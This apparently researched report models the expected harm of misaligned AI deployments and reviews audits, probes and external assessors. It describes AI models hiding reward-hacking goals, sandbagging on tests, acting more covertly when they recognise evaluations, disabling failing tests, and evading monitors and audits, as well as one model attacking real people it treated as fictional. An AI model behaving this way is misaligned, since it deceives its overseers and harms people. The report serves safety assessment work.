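The symbol Σ means "add up". The inner sum gives the average cost of one deployment in a category. The outer sum weights those averages by how common each category is, and F turns the result into a cost per year.

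Each deployment falls into one of three consequence classes (minor, serious or catastrophic) based on the worst harm it does, so the chances of the three classes add up to 100 percent for any category. The minor class includes deployments that do no noticeable harm.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula for misuse. It multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm a successful attack causes, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. An estimate for reward hacking should also subtract that baseline.

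The misuse formula then applies a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for access through a public interface and less for restricted access. It can be more than 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because people can then copy the model and strip out its safeguards. In the illustrative scheme, the attributes for scale and withdrawal already cover much of this, so adding a release multiplier could count the same effect twice.

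### A worked example

Every input in this example is invented. It sorts deployments by type alone to keep the arithmetic short, but a full estimate would have a row for each of the nine damage categories.

| Type | Share of deployments | Chance of serious harm | Chance of catastrophe | Share × serious | Share × catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.00006 |
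| Sycophancy | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 0.030 | 0.000003 |
| Sabotage-prone | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.0008 |
| Power-seeking | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| All | 1.00 | | | 0.092 | 0.002863 |

The average misaligned deployment has a 9.2 percent chance of doing serious harm and a 0.29 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Reward hacking and sycophancy account for about 65 percent of the serious harm, mainly because they are so common. Power-seeking models make up only 2 percent of deployments but account for about 70 percent of the chance of catastrophe. Sabotage-prone models account for most of the rest.

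To get a figure in dollars, suppose there are ten misaligned deployments a year and that the outcomes cost the amounts below.

| Outcome | Chance per deployment | Cost | Expected cost per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.905 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Serious | 0.092 | $10 million | $920,000 |
| Catastrophic | 0.002863 | $100 billion | $286 million |

The total expected harm is about $287 million per deployment, or $2.9 billion a year, and more than 99 percent of it comes from catastrophes. Serious harm is about 32 times as likely as a catastrophe, but its expected harm of $9.2 million a year is too small to change the rounded total. An analyst should therefore report the two separately. Doing so also avoids having to put a dollar value on outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control.

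With the same inputs, the average cost is about $2 million for a sycophantic deployment, $10.5 million for a reward-hacking one, $1 billion for a sabotage-prone one and $10 billion for a power-seeking one. The expected harm from one power-seeking deployment therefore equals that from about 5,000 sycophantic ones.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as one deployment. At ten deployments a year, the table implies a catastrophe about once every 35 years. If the analyst counted each customer's use of a model separately and got 1,000 deployments, the same table would imply almost three catastrophes a year. The chances must use the same unit as F, so Carlsmith's 25 percent doesn't belong in the power-seeking row.

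### What a safeguard would be worth

For each type of deployment, the table shows how much the three totals would fall if developers halved the number of deployments of that type and left the others unchanged.

| Type halved | Misaligned deployments | Serious harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −30% | −16% | −1% |
| Sycophancy | −15% | −16% | −0.05% |
| Sabotage-prone | −4% | −13% | −14% |
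| Power-seeking | −1% | −4% | −35% |

Halving power-seeking would do about 33 times as much to prevent catastrophes as halving reward hacking. A regulator who looked only at the number of misaligned deployments would instead think that halving reward hacking was 30 times as valuable.

Halving reward hacking also changes the mix of misaligned deployments, so those that remain are, on average, 41 percent more likely to end in catastrophe than the average was before. The upgrades in the NRC's reactor model had a similar effect.

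These results assume that the types are independent, which the training experiments give reason to doubt. If halving reward hacking also prevented a tenth of the power-seeking deployments, it would cut the chance of catastrophe by 8 percent instead of 1 percent.

### How much one guess matters

The least certain number in the example is the 0.10 chance that a power-seeking deployment ends in catastrophe. The next table varies it and keeps everything else the same.

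| Chance that a power-seeking deployment ends in catastrophe | Total chance of catastrophe per deployment | Power-seeking's part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000883 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 0.001063 | 19% |
| 0.04 | 0.001663 | 48% |
| 0.10 | 0.002863 | 70% |
| 0.50 | 0.010863 | 92% |

The total varies by a factor of about 12, and priorities change too. Below 0.04, sabotage-prone models contribute more to the chance of catastrophe than power-seeking ones do, so a company that cared only about catastrophes might reasonably work on sabotage first.

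The conclusion that halving reward hacking has low value is less sensitive to this guess, since halving it cuts the chance of catastrophe by between 0.3 and 3.4 percent across the whole range. That conclusion depends much more on the figure of 0.0001 for reward hacking. If that figure were 0.0033, reward hacking would contribute as much to the total as power-seeking does in the original example. A value that high isn't absurd, since a reward-hacking agent could fake a safety test.

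If an analyst finds a low guess of 0.001 and a high guess of 0.5 equally likely, the right number to enter is their average, about 0.25. Entering a compromise such as 0.02, which is about 20 times the low guess and a twenty-fifth of the high one, would make the total chance of catastrophe less than a quarter as large.

### Getting from test results to chances of harm

Developers already publish many test results measuring what their models can do, but these results don't show how likely harm is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the research group SaferAI, defines risk modelling as two tasks done together. Analysts first describe the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimate how likely and how harmful each path is. Capability measurements are inputs to these estimates, and the review criticises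 published risk estimates for mostly stopping at the measurements.

Tests for misalignment have the same limitation. To turn Claude Mythos 5's 60 percent attack rate in simulations into a chance of serious harm, an analyst would need to know how often the model meets situations like the simulated ones in its ordinary work, how often an attack succeeds and how much damage a successful attack does.

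Touzet and colleagues also warn that published estimates tend to neglect dependence between steps. Suppose an automated monitor misses 10 percent of attacks and a human reviewer also misses 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of attacks get past both. But if the reviewer looks only at what the monitor flags, every attack the monitor misses also gets past the reviewer, so at least 10 percent of attacks get through.

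Wisakanto and colleagues use their broad bands for steps that have no historical record from which to calculate exact figures. They also ask assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate so that others can challenge it.

Broad bands are enough for some decisions. In the worked example, the estimated harm from a power-seeking deployment is about 5,000 times that from a sycophantic one, so their order would stay the same even if each estimate could lie anywhere in a tenfold band. The estimate for a power-seeking deployment is only ten times that for a sabotage-prone one, so those two bands would meet. Multiplying banded numbers also widens the range. If a category's share, its chance of catastrophe and F each had a tenfold band, their product could vary by a factor of 1,000.

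### Asking experts

Expert surveys are another possible source. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 risks in late 2025. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Each expert rated the severity only of risks within their expertise.

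For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment at about 17 percent if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 9 percent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

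The survey's format is promising because an analyst would also fill in a row of a conditional probability table by dividing points among levels of harm. But the survey had a single row for misalignment, which it defined to include both reward hacking and power-seeking. Sycophancy had no row, and fits better under risks such as overreliance on AI. A separate risk, "dangerous capabilities", covered harm from misaligned systems as well as misuse, so adding its figure to the one for misalignment would count some catastrophes twice.

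The 17 percent also combines how often misaligned deployments happen with how dangerous each one is. If there were 50 independent misaligned deployments over the five years, the 17 percent would imply about a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe from each. With 500, it would imply about 0.04 percent. A survey like this can put a rough limit on the number of deployments multiplied by the risk of each, but it can't separate the two.

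The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of LEAP, a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions. The panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent and the public at 35 percent.

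The panel also considered a far worse event, in which AI causes more than 10 percent of the world's population to die within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The gap between the two rows is another reason to assess each generation of models separately.

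LEAP's forecasts don't separate types of misalignment either, and they include misuse and ordinary errors, but they can still be used to check a total. A 62 percent chance by 2050 is about 4 percent a year if the risk is constant. The worked example, with ten deployments a year, implies a 2.9 percent chance each year of a $100 billion catastrophe from misalignment alone. That leaves little of the 4 percent for smaller events that kill 50 people, or for the cyberattacks and infrastructure errors that the forecasters considered the most likely causes. Judged against the panel's forecasts, the example's invented inputs are probably too high.

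The two surveys are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts thought that if a major event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. That suggests an overall chance of about 16 percent by 2031 for an event that might kill only 50 people. The Delphi experts gave about the same chance, over a slightly shorter period, to a catastrophe caused by misalignment alone. Such a catastrophe would typically have to be thousands of times deadlier. The Delphi definition of catastrophe included harms such as mass surveillance, which may explain part of the difference.

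Differences in who answered may also explain part of the gap between the two surveys. Saeri and colleagues note that their experts were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that experts in a field often give higher chances of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They describe their results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. If an analyst entered either survey's figures in the table, the resulting estimate would reflect the choice of panel as much as the risk.

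Even so, the answers are far above what safety regulators usually accept. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study's website, says that most established frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That is about 2 percent a year, or 200 times the NRC's limit for core damage, which usually does much less harm than a catastrophe of this kind.

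### Starting from a limit

A company can also use the formula in reverse, by deciding how much risk it will accept and then working out how good its safeguards must be. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) does this in a draft safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software.

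The draft case sets a limit on the chance that three months of using the agent will lead to unacceptable harm. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, at any time during the robots' lifetime. The case then divides this limit among the possible causes of harm.

| Cause of harm | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
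| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 10,000 |

Harm without human malice has a limit of 1 in 20,000, split equally between mistakes and scheming, which here means intentionally and covertly pursuing an aim that conflicts with the company's. The equal split is a choice and doesn't reflect evidence that the two are equally likely. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't derive the overall limit from anything either.

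Each possible harm is assigned to one cause, so the limits can be added together, as the frequencies of reactor damage states are. Harms with several causes go under the dominant one, but Barrett and colleagues haven't yet tested this rule on mixed cases. Reward hacking, for example, would be hard to classify. If an agent secretly disabled a failing test and a robot later injured someone, the deception would look like scheming, although the fault in the software might have been an honest mistake.

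The draft's figures for scheming don't yet add up. Scheming could do harm through the robots' software or through the agent's direct actions on the company's systems. Barrett and colleagues allow the full 1 in 40,000 for the software route, which leaves nothing for direct actions.

A company can use a limit like this to work out how reliable its safeguards need to be. If RobotCorp believed there was a 1 percent chance that the agent would scheme, its safeguards could fail against a scheming agent up to 1 time in 400 and still meet the limit of 1 in 40,000. The draft case more cautiously assumes that the agent is misaligned, so the safeguards can fail no more than 1 time in 40,000.

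The categories could feed an estimate of harm one layer of protection at a time. RobotCorp plans to check the agent's code before using it and to build the robots with physical limits that no software can override. If each layer failed 1 time in 200, and the failures were independent, harm would get past both 1 time in 40,000.

Splitting the requirement also makes it easier to test. The company could show with 95 percent confidence that code checks miss no more than 1 harmful change in 200 by planting about 600 harmful changes and catching every one. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 40,000 directly would take about 120,000 trials. But a clever agent might hide harmful code better than the testers do, and Barrett and colleagues have not yet gathered evidence for any of the planned code checks.

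The same approach would work with damage categories. A company could set a limit for each category and refuse to deploy a model unless it could show that its safeguards met the limits. It would still have to defend the limits, but it wouldn't need to predict how many misaligned models the world will deploy.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

Many safety researchers would object that the table consists of guesses, and that multiplying guesses makes them look like measurements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons not to put numbers on loss of control. Unlike cyberattacks, it has no agreed breakdown into steps. No catastrophic case has happened, so there is no past rate to start from. And tests of what models are inclined to do are still too immature to supply reliable inputs.

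Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) make a similar distinction in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, which studies how smaller wars could add to the dangers of AI. They multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of success and the severity for terrorism, but decline to do so for loss of control because even rough estimates would create "false precision". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists variables such as a system's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world, but deliberately assigns no probabilities to existential outcomes.

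Carlucci and colleagues favour methods that look for dangerous situations without estimating how likely they are. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to the controller. Finally, they look for instructions that would be dangerous if given, omitted or given at the wrong time, and work out how that could happen.

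Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a typical AI company that lets an agent change its own code and infrastructure. One dangerous condition is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. Reversing this condition gives the rule that safeguards must always be at least as strong as the model's actual capabilities require. The company then needs a second rule for what to do if it finds that the safeguards are too weak. Both rules apply whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent or 10 percent.

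The researchers used a related method to look for gaps in AI companies' published safety frameworks and other public documents. The documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can cut it back, though the companies may have such a person without saying so. An analyst filling in the "withdrawal" attribute would want to know whether that person exists, and estimating a probability would not have raised that question.

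STPA is the safer choice when any figure would be little more than a guess, because it doesn't produce a number that could give false comfort. But it relies on judgement too. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts could draw different diagrams and find different hazards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* states that its version of the method doesn't address alignment or whether anyone should deploy more capable systems.

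STPA also can't show which problem to fix first. Suppose it identifies 50 dangerous situations and the company can deal with only ten. Whoever chooses the ten will rely on beliefs about likelihood and severity, whether or not anyone writes them down.

Nuclear analysts faced a version of this problem in the NRC's 1990 study of five plants. Experiments and computer models couldn't settle some important questions about severe accidents, so the NRC asked panels of experts for ranges of plausible values and their reasons. For Surry, one of the five plants, the analysts carried that uncertainty through 200 runs of the assessment. The inputs were partly educated guesses, but other engineers could see each one and test how much it affected the results.

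AI analysts can copy the procedure more easily than the knowledge behind it. The nuclear experts answered fairly narrow physical questions, such as how much pressure a containment building could withstand, and they had related experiments and calculations to draw on. In most AI surveys, respondents answer direct questions about catastrophe. To follow the nuclear example more closely, researchers could ask experts how often a particular monitor would miss an agent trying to evade it, or how long a company would take to withdraw a model. They could then check some of the answers and give more weight to experts who had been accurate.

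Probabilities and fixed rules are also less opposed than the objection suggests. Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm requirements for unacceptable events. For AI, an analyst could estimate losses from reward hacking, where companies can count tasks and faults, and apply a fixed rule to power-seeking. For example, however small the estimated chance of catastrophe, a company might refuse to give any model privileged access until the company's monitoring had stopped a comparable model that was trying to evade it.

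## Can anyone tell which category a model belongs in?

At the Surry plant, the damage state depends on which equipment has failed. If analysts doubt that a pump works, engineers can run it, and it will perform the same whether or not anyone is watching.

Company records can show how many people use a misaligned AI model and what it can access, but an analyst has to infer the type of misalignment, and whether the model hides it, from indirect evidence. That evidence includes the model's behaviour, its internal activity and how its developer trained it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that the most direct test, putting a model where it could do serious harm and seeing what it does, is unsafe.

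### Blind audits

Researchers can test this inference by planting a flaw in a model and asking investigators to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden reward-hacking objective, and three found the objective.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess, which removed most confessions. The agent questioned a model at length, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

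The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 percent with the best tool, in which a second AI wrote many different passages for the model to continue. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3 percent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is more like a future model with a flaw that nobody planted.

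The agent sometimes misinterpreted the right evidence. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that plainly described this, but mistook it for sycophancy. In a damage-category scheme, that error would put a detected problem in the wrong category. None of the 14 behaviours is power-seeking as the illustrative scheme defines it, so these success rates don't cover the type for which a mistake matters most.

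*AuditBench* has no harmless models either, so it can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) does include some. One team prepared five models, two that hid their abilities on certain tests and three that were harmless. The team gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

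After 160 hours, a second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only one it considered fit to deploy was hiding its abilities. The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and ended up classifying two of the five correctly.

Training worked better as a remedy than as a way to tell the models apart. Showing a model one correct solution to a task restored the full performance of both models that had been hiding it, but it also improved some of the harmless models. A developer may sometimes be able to fix this kind of flaw without knowing which models have it.

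Anthropic's auditors did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a person working with an automated auditor on models that would sabotage Anthropic but had not been trained to hide it.

| Exercise | Planted flaw | Found | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Reward-hacking objective | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
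| Sheshadri and colleagues, conversation only | 14 hidden behaviours | In 35.5% of runs | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 14 hidden behaviours | In 58% of runs | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Hidden abilities | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | Hidden abilities | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Open sabotage | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |

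An analyst can't use these figures as error rates in an estimate because, as Taylor and colleagues say, the sample is too small. Even the best result in the table, three catches out of three, is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 63 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The exercises do suggest that auditors can catch a model that makes no effort to hide, but that they can't be relied on to catch one that tries to.

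### Evidence from inside the model

Reading a model's internal activity might reveal what it conceals, since a model may control its words better than the computation behind them. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that looks for a pattern in that activity. An early probe by Anthropic could tell almost perfectly whether a model was about to write insecure code. But researchers had planted that behavior in the model, and Anthropic left open whether a probe would also detect deception that arises naturally.

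A detector can score well overall and still miss many deceptive runs when false alarms are kept rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims scored 0.979 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2 percent of innocent conversation turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs, and at 1 percent it caught 18.9 percent.

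Even a 2 percent false alarm rate per turn is high for an agent that works all day. If false alarms were independent, an innocent run of 20 turns would have a 33 percent chance of setting off at least one. The researchers also replayed the deceptive agents' records to a second model and probed that model's activity, not the agents' own.

More elaborate interpretability tools have so far added little to plain questioning. In *AuditBench*, these tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models and slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. One tool, which adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more honest, often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

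A more promising method is to train a copy of the model and question the copy. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, took 14 of the *AuditBench* models that hide a secret and trained a fresh version of the underlying model to imitate each one's answers to everyday questions. The copies picked up the secret faster than the habit of hiding it. When asked directly, the originals revealed the secret about 22 percent of the time, and the copies about 65 percent at the stage of training when they revealed it most often. An auditor who saw three random answers could name at least the topic of the secret in 78 percent of attempts with the copies, compared with 38 percent with the originals.

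Prasanna and colleagues also checked for false confessions by copying a model with no secret. For 12 of the 14 secrets, the copy "confessed" at most 1.5 percent of the time, but for the other two the rate reached 16.5 percent. The method worked much less well when the copy started from a different base model. It also hasn't been tested on the kind of model it is meant for, because no existing test model reliably evades an audit by planning.

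Training records are the least developed of the three kinds of evidence. A model that learned to cheat during training deserves suspicion, but the cheating alone doesn't settle its category, because inoculation prompting can keep cheating from spreading to other behavior. None of the studies above measures how often an auditor with the full training history would identify the type correctly, and until recently outsiders rarely saw that history.

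### Models that recognise tests

Every behavioural test relies on the model acting in the test as it would in use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), leading models can tell records of tests from records of real use far better than chance. On some benchmarks, three of them gave an average probability above 83 percent that they were looking at a test.

A model may be able to tell tests from real use when asked, but not do so on its own. Souly and colleagues therefore measure this ability separately from how often a model mentions unprompted that it might be in a test. They also doubt that making tests more realistic will solve the problem. Companies don't yet use AI in many of the most worrying situations, such as control over critical systems, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test however realistic the details are.

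A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change what it does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment from a study of scheming that OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published in September 2025. The model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. Such models look milder in tests than they are in use, so analysts who rely on the tests will put too many of them in the milder categories.

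A clean audit result can be misleading if power-seeking models recognise the audit. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is power-seeking, and uses an audit that would catch 60 percent of power-seeking models and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 4.5 percent. But if power-seeking models usually recognise the audit, so that it catches only 10 percent of them, the chance falls only to 9.5 percent. An analyst who didn't know that models could recognise the audit would wrongly lower the estimate to 4.5 percent.

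A model's belief that nothing is real can also make its conduct worse. Claude Mythos 5 referred to real people as characters in an exercise while it attacked them. A test that provokes such a model could put it in too severe a category. That mistake is probably less dangerous than putting it in one that is too mild, but it means that an analyst can't correct for test recognition by moving every model to a more severe category.

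### What a wrong category costs

The invented table from the worked example can put a price on these errors. In that table, 60 percent of misaligned deployments are reward-hacking and 2 percent are power-seeking, and the average chance of catastrophe is 0.002863. Suppose that 1 percent of the deployments labelled reward-hacking are really power-seeking. That is 0.6 percent of all deployments, and each has a 0.10 chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 0.0001:

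0.002863 + 0.006 × (0.10 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.00346

The true chance of catastrophe is 21 percent higher than the estimate. The true chance of serious harm is only about 2 percent higher, so an analyst who checked the labels against everyday losses would probably not notice anything wrong.

If instead 1 percent of the deployments labelled power-seeking are really reward-hacking, the chance of catastrophe is 0.7 percent lower than the estimate. The two errors differ in size only because the reward-hacking group is 30 times as large as the power-seeking group. A single misplaced deployment shifts the estimate by the same amount whichever group it was wrongly placed in.

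The 21 percent could easily be too low. The power-seeking models mislabeled as reward hackers are probably the ones that hide best, and they may also be the most dangerous. If their chance of causing a catastrophe were 0.20, the estimate would be short by 42 percent. It would be short by 70 percent if auditors caught only half of all power-seeking models, leaving another 2 percent of deployments mislabeled as reward hackers.

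### Should doubtful cases go up?

These figures seem to support putting every doubtful deployment in the more severe category, especially when the category determines which safeguards a deployment gets. Suppose extra safeguards cost $10 million and halve the chance that a power-seeking deployment ends in a $100 billion catastrophe, from 10 to 5 percent. If the model is power-seeking, the safeguards save an expected $5 billion, so they are worth buying whenever the chance that it is power-seeking exceeds 0.2 percent.

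That threshold is so low that every misaligned deployment would move up, and the categories would no longer separate anything. In the example, 2 percent of misaligned deployments are power-seeking, so a misaligned deployment is already at ten times the threshold when the analyst knows nothing else about it. The threshold also depends on the least certain number in the table, the chance that a power-seeking deployment ends in catastrophe. If that chance is 0.001 instead of 0.10, the safeguards are worthwhile only when the suspected probability of power-seeking is above 20 percent.

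Assigning upward also inflates the estimate. If an analyst moved a tenth of the reward-hacking deployments into the power-seeking category and none of them sought power, the estimated chance of catastrophe would triple, to 0.0089, although no model had become more dangerous. Three out of four deployments in the category would be misclassified. A company with time to investigate only some of them would spend most of it on the misclassified ones, and staff who keep finding nothing may stop looking carefully.

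Safeguards and risk estimates are better handled separately. When a deployment's category is uncertain, the company can apply the safeguards for the severe category while the analyst weights each possible category by its probability. A deployment with a 90 percent chance of being a reward hacker and a 10 percent chance of being power-seeking would count as nine-tenths of one and a tenth of the other, so its chance of catastrophe would be about 0.01. The mixed-type rules, which are for models that do both, don't apply here because the model has only one type and the analyst doesn't know which.

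### The undetermined category

Sometimes the evidence is too weak to estimate the odds that a model belongs in each category. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A scheme with no option to withhold judgment would force analysts to guess, and they would tend to put a model with no bad results on file in a mild category.

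An "undetermined" category would give every deployment a place, as the nuclear rules require, but it would break the rule that cases in one category should lead to similar harm. The analyst would still need a number for this category, and using the average for all misaligned deployments would be a mistake because a model that is good at hiding is more likely than others to end up undetermined. Reporting the total twice, once with these deployments treated as reward-hacking and once as power-seeking, would at least show how much the total depends on them.

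The category also needs rules, or developers could leave awkward models in it forever. A sensible minimum would be:

- The deployment gets the safeguards of the worst type that the evidence can't rule out.
- The analyst writes down what evidence would settle the matter.
- The label expires on a set date, after which the company has to produce that evidence or restrict the model.

Other categories shouldn't be permanent either. Nuclear operators revise a PRA when they change equipment or learn more from running the plant, which engineers call a "living PSA". Reasons to review an AI deployment's category would include a new version of the model, new tools or permissions, an incident, and the discovery that a test the analyst relied on doesn't work. The last is easy to overlook. If models turn out to recognise a particular audit, every deployment that was put in a mild category because of that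 audit needs another review, even if the deployment hasn't changed.

### What outside assessors could add

Until this autumn, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all of its deployments, which an analyst needs to know to fill in the "monitoring" attribute.

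In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its own arrangement with four organisations. The table draws on their terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

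| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Attributes it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether their reasoning would give them away | Type, concealment, monitoring |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well its monitors work | Type, monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Type |
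| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Type, concealment |

These assessors will see the kind of evidence the blind audits lacked. METR can sample versions of a model from different points in training, so it could see whether cheating turned into something worse. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team of six will spend four months on questions including whether training rewards subversion and whether subversion occurs in internal use. Transluce's work is the most useful for judging existing labels, because a flaw in OpenAI's tests would affect every model that passed them. None of the four plans to record what OpenAI's customers let a model access, so the information for part of the label would still have to come from elsewhere.

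Assessors have less access than employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states this and describes six weeks of work on a handful of models, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

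The terms of publication matter as much as the access. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. These terms are still looser than those of June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

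Anthropic's redactions illustrate such terms in practice. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and found five redactions, which withheld little information from the public. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and which of them depended on redacted evidence.

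A company might be less likely to remove a damage category than most other findings, because a label like "power-seeking, concealed, monitoring does not work" gives competitors almost nothing to copy. But readers would have to take the label on trust, and the blind audits show that competent investigators can be confident and wrong. An assessor could help by publishing its error rates on models with planted flaws alongside its verdict on the real model.

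The restriction on unreleased models is harder to work around. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Anthropic considers a catastrophe more likely when its own models are used internally. The public could therefore learn the category of a chatbot but not of the agent helping to train its successor. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on a model's category even if the public never sees it.
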